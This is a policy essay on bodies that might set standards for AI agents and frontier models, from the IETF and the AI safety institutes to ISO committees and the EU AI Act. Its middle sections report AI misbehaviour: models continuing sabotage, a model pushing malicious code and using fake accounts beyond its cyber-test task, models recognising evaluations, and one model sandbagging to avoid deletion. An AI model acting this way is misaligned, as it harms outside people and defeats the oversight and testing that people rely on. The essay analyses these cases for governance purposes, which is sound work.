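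The IETF mostly looks after the protocols that agent protocols are built on. MCP already uses IETF protocols to carry messages and grant access, and its maintainers are coordinating with two IETF working groups. One looks after OAuth, which lets a person give an app limited access to an account without handing over a password. The other, WIMSE, works on how programs identify themselves to each other.

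The IETF also set up a group in early 2025 to give websites a standard way to state whether AI developers may use their pages, for example to train models. The group missed its first deadline, in August 2025. Even a finished standard would only express the website's wishes. When an AI company obeys, the publisher benefits and the company gives up data, so this is much closer to the second game than to the first.

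The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's standards, hosts community groups on agent protocols and on a way for web pages to offer their functions to agents as tools. These groups can publish proposals, but their reports are not W3C standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has started work on standards for agents, as has a Chinese government research academy. Bucknall and colleagues warn that slow, formal processes may lose to quicker industry projects. The ITU, through a committee that is now its standards arm, was ISO's partner on OSI, which lost to the quicker TCP/IP effort.

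### How does a server know whose agent is calling?

MCP's access rules rely on a person at a browser who can click "allow". They fail when an agent runs overnight on a company's servers, or hands part of a job to a second agent that should have fewer permissions. Developers often get around the problem by pasting in a long-lived access key, which works for anyone who gets hold of it. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes agent identity a priority, but the working group for it was still forming in August (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

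Many others have proposed ways to identify AI agents. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) describes efforts by GLEIF, which oversees the identification codes that companies use in financial markets, and FIDO, an industry alliance for logging in without passwords. Doug Cossa, an American intelligence official, has called for digital IDs for agents and acknowledged that the US government has no common system for them across its agencies (PYMNTS, August 2026). Another proposal, the Agent Name Service, is for a directory of agents modelled on the domain name system.

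A single directory that every agent had to consult would give whoever ran it some of ICANN's power, but agents may not need one. MCP's preferred way of registering an app identifies it by a web address, and MCP's maintainers are working on server descriptions that would be published at a standard location on a website. Both rely on domain names, so agents can use the internet's existing registry. But domain names can't establish which person gave an agent its authority or how far that authority goes.

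### Could the connection carry safety duties?

A server owner has good reasons to demand identification and limit permissions. If a bank lets an unknown agent move money, the bank may have to cover any loss. It can refuse any agent that doesn't show whom it acts for, and the agent's developer will comply because customers want agents that work with their banks. The incentives are the same as in the first game, so such duties could spread without a law.

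Logging is a harder case. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that NIST's project would examine records that trace an action back to the agent and then to the person who authorised it. The bank will keep such records for its own disputes, but it has less reason to share them, and each server's log covers only its own part of the job. An agent preparing a fraud could look up names with one service, write letters with another and open accounts with a third, and all three logs might look harmless.

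Servers can be dangerous too. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked properly for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider. MCP lets servers label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive, but a malicious server can apply the wrong label.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest encouraging certification in the ways that helped HTTPS spread, with free tools that scan and certify servers, warnings when an agent connects to an uncertified server, and large customers that insist on certification. The makers of AI apps could push server developers to get certified, as Chrome pushed websites to adopt HTTPS. Claude's directory listed over 950 MCP servers in July 2026 and reached millions of people a day, so developers would accept a good deal of checking to be listed. The AAIF could write a common certification test.

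Duties on the app makers themselves would be much harder to pass. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all have seats on the board, and some of them can veto new policies during the startup period. At a 2025 session on internet and AI governance, Alejandro Pisanty, a former ICANN board member, asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would ever "come together and agree to limit themselves" (transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, 2025). OpenAI and Google have since come together in the AAIF, but sharing a message format hardly limits either company.

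Even good rules for connecting agents would not govern the models that run them. An agent can stay within its permissions and still give a user dangerous instructions, because the danger is in the text it writes. A2A also lets companies connect their agents without revealing how those agents work, which is a large part of its appeal to companies that compete with each other.

An agent can also avoid the protocols by operating a website through a browser, as a person would, or by writing its own code to reach a service. And a developer can train a model with dangerous abilities and use it in-house for months before the model exchanges any messages with another company's software.

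## Could AI safety institutes become the steward?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop ways to measure their risks. They sometimes test a model before its release, so they can look for dangers that agent protocols do not address. This makes them good candidates to write common rules for testing frontier models. They are much less likely to get developers to act on the results, because most of them can test a closed model before release only if its developer agrees.

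### Who they are

The best-known institute is the UK's, which the government founded in 2023. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding and was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. It is a research organisation within the science ministry and had more than 30 researchers by the spring of 2024. UK AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, looking at their abilities in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology.

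Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024. According to the consultancy EY, the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to give CAISI access to models before release. The law firm DWT (2026) describes CAISI's focus as national security, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

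The EU AI Office differs from both because it enforces the AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. Japan's institute belongs to a government technology agency, and Singapore's is based at a university.

These bodies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea formed an international network in November 2024. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK coordinates it, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

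### A pre-release test from start to finish

A pre-release test begins with an agreement in which the developer decides which version of the model the institute gets, for how long, and whether the testers can see only its answers or also its internal workings. These agreements are mostly confidential, but METR, a private evaluator, has disclosed some of its own terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. A government institute may be able to negotiate better terms.

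The institute then runs its tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for sabotage. The testers had four models, including a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, each work as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. A model that secretly spoiled safety research there could do the same in a real laboratory. The testers also checked whether the models could tell the simulation from real use.

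In a later round, UK AISI found that none of the models it tested sabotaged research unprompted. It also tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Anthropic has since replaced all four models, but these rates are an example of the kind of measurement a developer receives.

The developer may publish some of the results in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model. If the results are bad, the developer can retrain the model, add safeguards, restrict access, delay the release or release the model anyway. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can block the release. There is also no common standard for whether 7% is too high, so even a developer that wanted to comply would have to choose its own limit.

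Testing dangerous models carries its own risks, and UK AISI, which hopes to set testing rules for others, made a serious mistake in its own tests. In July 2026 it discovered that models in its hacking tests had taken action against real people. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model's task was to retrieve data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did, and the model went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The institute disclosed the mistake in an incident report in August and has since tightened its security.

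### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on access to models before release, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It sets deadlines for government agencies but requires nothing of developers. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, describes a stronger order that asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review their models.

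The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to produce two things. One was a classified way to measure how well a model can hack, with a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The other was a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
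- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still be within the order's framework. The order also states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

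An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

The agencies met their deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests cover only cybersecurity. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access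 to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

A secret threshold can't function like an IETF standard, because a company in Paris or Hangzhou can't check its own model against it and outside engineers can't object that the test is badly designed. There are still good reasons to keep a hacking test secret, since publishing it could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. The order also moved the key decision away from CAISI, the body that works with other countries' institutes. It never mentions CAISI and gives NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role.

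### What the joint tests measured

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, members tried common methods on Meta's Llama 3.1. In the second, they tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which they could do without asking the developers. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 hacking tasks for agents.

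The third exercise tested agents more thoroughly. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one strand, led by Singapore, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another, led by the UK, on cybersecurity. The first strand used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

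Two models acted as agents, using simulated tools that could do no real damage. Two other models judged the agents' actions, and then people who knew the language did too. The main measures were how often the agents passed and how often an AI judge disagreed with the human judge.

An agent had to refuse a criminal task to pass it, but failed an innocent task if it refused. An agent that refused everything would therefore do well only on the criminal tasks, but an institute that counted every refusal as safe would have given it a perfect score. Institutes need to agree on many scoring choices like this one before they can compare results.

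The fraud and leak tests could not show how closely institutes would agree if each tested the same model independently, because Singapore ran the main tests and only France and South Korea ran variations of their own. The other members translated tasks, judged responses in their languages and helped with the analysis. If an agent did worse in Kiswahili than in Korean, the cause could be the model, the translation or a stricter judge. Seah and colleagues say they aimed to find problems in the methods rather than to rank models, which is reasonable for such a new field. But to develop a testing standard, several institutes would have to run the same test separately and publish how far apart their results were, much as engineers connect two companies' routers to check that they work together.

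Few members may be able to do that. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, recorded what each of the ten members did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from judging responses to writing its own tasks, including ten on fraud in the third exercise, but has no documented role in running a model. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. The United States did not take part in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part doesn't give an institute authority over what to test, how to test it or what to publish.

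### When a model suspects a test

A test is useful as a standard only if a model behaves the same way afterwards. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) gives reason to doubt that it will. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

Suppose a model sabotages one real task in ten but never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the institute will see sabotage in only 4% × 10% = 0.4% of them, and the model will look 25 times safer than it is. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 10%.

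The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The 96% and 43% figures come from different tests and measure different things. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which is what a tester most needs to know.

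Testers can't rely on a model's output to show whether it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports UK AISI's results for the older Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time, though its output mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and mentioned this in 11% of interactions. Suspicion also seems to be highest in the tests that matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts overall, but more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy.

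The problem has already affected how people interpret the July incident. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. Better training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised the test. A model could meet a standard that required a certain score either way.

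Car makers have exploited the same weakness. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Its engineers did this on purpose, but a model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects tests of ability less than tests of behaviour. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown it can do so, whether or not it thought the exercise was real. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

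The evaluator Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to models' internal workings. Testers could then look for signs of suspicion that a model doesn't put into words, and suppress them to see whether its behaviour changes. The Institute for Security and Technology would rely less on pre-release tests and more on staged releases, monitoring models in use and responding well to incidents. Both ideas are sensible, but they need more cooperation from the developer than a simple test does.

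In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also found that many of the properties that let one AI system catch another's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. Monitoring a model after release can therefore only partly make up for what the tests miss.

### From Fort's plan to the first common guidance

Fort (2024) made the early case for the institutes as standard-setters in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. Fort argued that they combined technical staff with a government's credibility, already worked across borders, and could bring together their countries' companies and researchers. Fort wanted them to contribute to formal standards bodies, which were slow and had concentrated on general AI standards rather than frontier safety. The paper compared three groups of countries in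 which the institutes could work.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | A suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries on the main international AI standards committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

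The network that emerged closely matches the first group, except that it includes Kenya and leaves out Germany and Italy. It has not produced the standard that Fort thought would suit that group. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had urged the network to start by agreeing on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks.

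Instead, its first common guidance, completed in July 2026, is about automated tests. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that a computer can grade, mainly tests of ability. It tells evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start and to check the automatic grader against human judgement. For comparisons between models, it recommends always scoring every model the same way but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a badly chosen prompt can hide an ability.

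The guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether it helps people do harm, or how to interpret results. Its advice partly applies to agents, but it leaves their special problems to other documents. These omissions include most of the hard questions about frontier safety, though UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

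It is still a technical rule book that ten members agreed on in under two years, and nobody has to follow it. It is written for outside evaluators, who benefit from using it because a result is more useful if others can compare it with theirs. This resembles the first game, in which networks adopt a protocol because others use it. Developers may find it useful too, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects their evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

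### Would developers follow an institute?

A developer can benefit from taking a government test because it gets a free second opinion from specialists, who may have classified information about weapons or cyberattacks. Acting on a bad result is less attractive because it puts the developer back in the second game. The first of the four conditions, that complying benefits the developer who complies, therefore holds for taking the test but often not for acting on a bad result.

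The institutes do best on the second condition, visibility. They can see a model's faults before customers do, and with enough access they could look for causes that no customer could find. But they don't necessarily make those faults public, and outsiders can't even tell which companies have joined the American programme. On the third condition, the institutes have nothing like ICANN's root zone to offer.

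Developers' consent is less of an obstacle with open-weight models, such as those in the second joint exercise. Key developers have also committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). But a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, and may be most tempted to when the results are bad.

Politics can change an institute's purpose faster than it changes the IETF's. Within three years, the British and American institutes both lost "safety" from their names, and the White House gave the most important American testing decision to an intelligence agency. The companies' plan for their own standards body also overlaps with CAISI's work. Still, the institutes' technical work has arguably changed less than their names. The network's guidance draws heavily on a NIST document, and UK AISI has kept testing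 and made new agreements with Australia in May 2026 and Germany in June. The ten-member network can also survive if one government loses interest, although losing the United States would hurt most because most of the leading developers are there.

Neutrality is the hardest condition to meet. An institute works for a government that usually wants its own country's companies to win. In 2025 CAISI published a comparison that found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The findings may well have been right, but DeepSeek had little reason to see CAISI as neutral. A Chinese or European developer would find it even harder to trust the NSA, which spies on foreign governments, with an unreleased model.

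China is not a member of the network. Its counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research institutions launched in 2025. Fort saw US-China agreement as a separate track, limited to subjects that build trust, such as plans for handling incidents. Such a track still looks more realistic than Chinese membership of a network in which intelligence agencies may see the results.

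Chinese testers can use the network's published methods without joining it, just as countries that saw TCP/IP as an American product could still run it.

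## Could formal standards organisations write the rules for frontier models?

Formal standards organisations such as ISO and IEEE could write rules for how frontier developers manage risks, and an American body began doing so in 2026. They are much less likely to set limits on a model's capabilities, because measurements of them are still unreliable and a standard often takes three years to write. But they have two advantages over the safety institutes' network: China takes part, and governments can build their standards into law.

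### Delegations, drafts and ballots

The main international committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies. Its American chair, Wael William Diab, describes the voting rule as one country, one vote.

In April 2026 Singapore proposed a standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Countries first vote on whether to start work on such a proposal. One such vote, on the project in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), stayed open for 85 days. If the countries agree, experts in a working group write a draft, which all the members then comment and vote on at several stages. Each country settles its position in a national "mirror committee", according to India's standards body, BIS. A late draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating countries that vote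 are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

ISO gives projects a target of 18, 24 or 36 months, but the targets slip. In October 2024, the head of SC 42's group on trustworthiness listed two projects that were moving to 36 months, one from 24 and the other from 18 (Filip, 2024, *Opening Plenary Report*).

Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which belongs to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It also works through national delegations, but larger countries' votes count for more in the final ballot. Members must adopt an approved European standard at home and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The two committees can develop standards jointly, so Europe doesn't have to write its own version of every standard.

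IEEE, an engineers' association, admits individuals and companies instead of countries. A standard passes if at least 75% of the balloting group return their ballots and 75% of those voting yes or no approve it. A project normally has up to four years to finish. Fort doubts that IEEE is truly international, because its participants are disproportionately American. Yet its standards for Ethernet and Wi-Fi are used worldwide, because a laptop built without them couldn't connect to most networks.

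The IETF, by contrast, has no national delegations or formal ballots, and anyone can read its standards for free.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A management standard sets out how an organisation should run its processes, such as by requiring a car maker to keep records of its brake tests. A performance standard sets out what a product must achieve, such as a car stopping within 70 metres from 100 km/h.

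SC 42's best-known product, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management standard. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, gives named people responsibility for it, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and audits itself. An outside auditor can then certify the company, first by reading its documents and then by checking whether its staff follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks.

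Suppose a developer's procedures require a hacking test before each release and a committee to review the result. A new model completes 30 of 40 practice break-ins. The committee discusses this, records its reasons and approves the release. The auditor has little to object to, because the company followed its procedure. A competitor with the same certificate might hold back any model that completed more than five break-ins.

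The certificate would show that both companies test for the risk, have someone in charge of it and record their decisions. This is useful to a customer because a careless company may do none of these things. But the certificate wouldn't show how much either company's model could help someone planning a cyberattack, and it would stay the same after the next, stronger model came out.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. About eighteen months later, its model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during the UK AISI test. The certification did not predict this behaviour and was not designed to do so.

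### Why not set a limit on the model itself?

A performance standard for hacking would need a test and a pass mark, and both are hard to define. Suppose a model breaks into a target in 5% of its attempts. A tester who runs it once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who runs it 50 times has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The standard would have to fix the number of attempts, the tools the model can use and the computing power it can spend, but an attacker doesn't have to follow them.

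Brake engineers faced similar questions about test conditions, such as road surface, tyres and load, and settled them long ago. Brakes are also easier to test than frontier models, which can perform much better with a different prompt and may detect that they are being tested.

Singapore's proposal covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This is a sensible place to start, because people have to agree on how to test before they can agree on a score. The proposal would not settle which score is too dangerous, which is partly a political question.

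The other difficulty is that formal standards take years to write. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the subject of ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2019, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic for a page. The committee approved the project a year later (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023, nine months after the release of GPT-4. The delay did little harm to a management standard, because an instruction to assess the risks suits any model, but a hacking test designed around GPT-2 would have been useless by the time it was published.

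Standards are also slow to change after publication. Fort notes that ISO typically revises its standards every five years, although a committee can start sooner. The ballot on whether to begin a project lasted 85 days, almost as long as the best open-weight model's lag behind the best closed one in December 2026.

NIST is trying to shorten the process with "zero drafts". It collects comments, writes a thorough preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), the first draft was open for comment until 16 September 2026. The draft offers templates for describing datasets and models to the public, so it too concerns documentation. Even if a zero draft saved a year, a performance standard could still be out of date by the time it was published.

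### How European law lends force to a private standard

The EU's AI Act sets many of its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The European Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC to turn these into detailed standards. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes the standard "harmonised". A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the matching legal requirements (the "presumption of conformity"), and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance in its own way, which is usually slower and riskier.

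The standard remains formally voluntary, but the law makes following it the easiest way to enter a market of about 450 million people. This changes the second game, because the company itself now benefits from following the rule.

The arrangement depends on standards, which came late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the dates. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one that August. In October 2025 they agreed to let some of the delayed drafts skip the final vote if the public consultation beforehand went well.

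The EU then postponed deadlines in the law itself, citing the missing standards as one reason. The Council gave final approval in June 2026 to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that includes the delay (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Most high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

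Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only gained time. That is a fair criticism as far as the Act's demands on companies go, which Raposo considers excessive, but sixteen months is substantial extra time for the standards writers. Their private committee also held an odd kind of power, since it delayed a law by not finishing its work.

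The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers quality management, so Europe too has begun with a management standard. The other harmonised standards were still in development that month.

When a private standard carries legal weight, people outside the committee have more reason to want to know how it was written. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public can have an overriding interest in reading them for free. Standards bodies, however, have traditionally earned part of their income from sales. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the writing of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency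 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed replacing the 2012 regulation on which the whole system is based. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology.

### The Code of Practice as a stand-in

None of these standards covers frontier models as such. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for it. Instead, the Commission points developers to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but that only a harmonised standard gives the presumption of conformity.

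By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list.

Much of the safety chapter resembles a management standard. Its Commitment 8 requires a developer to decide who oversees severe risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks it. These duties needed enough explanation that DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, published a legal analysis with a checklist, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The code requires developers to test their models, but each developer largely sets its own level of acceptable risk. Two signatories could therefore reach opposite decisions about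 the same hacking score, as in the certificate example.

The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show its compliance in another way because it refused to sign. The Commission has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026), and the Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

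On 17 September the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, discussed enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, thinks the agenda resembles that of a regulator already handling cases. An agenda is weak evidence that such cases exist, although the legal powers to pursue them do.

### A formal project on frontier risks

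SC 42 appears to have no project devoted specifically to frontier risks, though Singapore's testing proposal comes closest. The United States has one at INCITS, an American standards developer for information technology. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to join the project, INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". It is to cover everything from identifying to dealing with risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats.

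The project's title and scope suggest another management standard. It could still be useful, because ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit a bank with a chatbot as well as OpenAI, while a standard for frontier developers could require far more specific tests and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry group, supports the project, so its members may well follow the resulting standard. They will presumably also try to keep it close to what they already do.

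INCITS also runs the American mirror committee for SC 42, so a framework that succeeded in the United States could go to the international committee as an American proposal. It would then need votes from countries that had no part in writing it.

### Procurement, trade and China

Formal bodies may matter more than their slow output suggests. A government can require an ISO certificate in its contracts without writing any technical rules itself. The American mandate to buy OSI products failed, but it required agencies to leave a network their colleagues already used. Earning a certificate doesn't cut a supplier off from anyone, so a purchasing rule has a better chance here. The rule would reach only developers that want government business, and the certificate would still cover only their processes.

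World Trade Organization rules also give international standards some weight. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members should generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. ISO lists the WTO among the organisations in liaison with SC 42. If SC 42 published a test for AI models, a country that demanded a different one might have to justify its choice to its trading partners. The effect on frontier models is uncertain, because the agreement covers goods, while access to a model over the internet looks more like a service. Governments can also claim exceptions for national security, and probably would do so for frontier AI.

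Chinese participation is the better argument for using formal standards organisations. China has the same vote as the United States in SC 42, and a Chinese expert, Ning Sun, leads one of its working groups. An American chairs the committee, and ANSI, the American standards institute, runs its secretariat. SC 42 is therefore one of the few places where Chinese and American specialists routinely agree on technical texts about AI.

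They have mostly agreed on terminology, data quality and management, however, and there is no reason to expect them to agree as easily on a limit on hacking ability. The Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) observes that bodies with many kinds of participants, such as the IETF, have often worked well when they had narrow technical aims. Broader questions raise political disagreements, and small organisations and poorer countries often lack the time and money to take part. Countries have equal votes in SC 42, but a country that can't send an expert to the working group has less influence.

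### Would developers need these bodies?

Formal bodies meet the neutrality condition better than the other three conditions for voluntary authority. No intelligence agency or small group of companies controls SC 42, and a Chinese developer has less reason to distrust its standards than a test from CAISI. Large companies still have plenty of influence because they can pay employees to sit on national committees.

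Companies have a strong incentive to follow a standard when certification wins them customers or makes it easier to comply with European law, but much less when the standard would require them to delay a profitable model for the benefit of others. The EU could strengthen that incentive with a harmonised standard for frontier models, but developers would then be responding mainly to the threat of fines from the Commission, and only for models they wanted to offer in Europe.

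An auditor can see when a company breaches a management standard, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. The public sees the certificate but rarely the audit report. Both the auditor and the public may miss a dangerous ability in the model.

Like the safety institutes, formal standards bodies have no equivalent of the root zone. A government can require developers to meet a standard before entering its market, but the government, rather than the standards body, then has the power to exclude them.

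## Could the frontier companies' own standards body do it?

The frontier companies could probably agree on common tests and audit rules faster than ISO's committees could, because they own the models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. Getting one of them to act on a bad result would be much harder. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing a joint standards body since the summer of 2026, but in early December it still appeared to be only a plan.

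### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies already have a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In the founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the four companies promised to work on tests and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions. The Forum now lists its tasks as identifying good practice and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping organisations share information.

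Its publications include briefs on how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge and on what a company's safety framework should contain. In 2025 its members agreed to warn one another about newly discovered weaknesses and threats. Its AI safety fund is worth more than $10 million, according to *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina. That sum is less than a tenth of what the British government first gave the taskforce that became UK AISI.

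The Forum can't fine a member or delay a release. If a brief recommends testing a model with its safeguards off, so that testers see the most it can do, a member can test it with the safeguards on and release it anyway.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, but that they had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but anyone can check the published frameworks for these omissions. Four of the five companies have belonged to the Forum, but three years of sharing good practice have not given them common limits.

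### Hassabis's proposal

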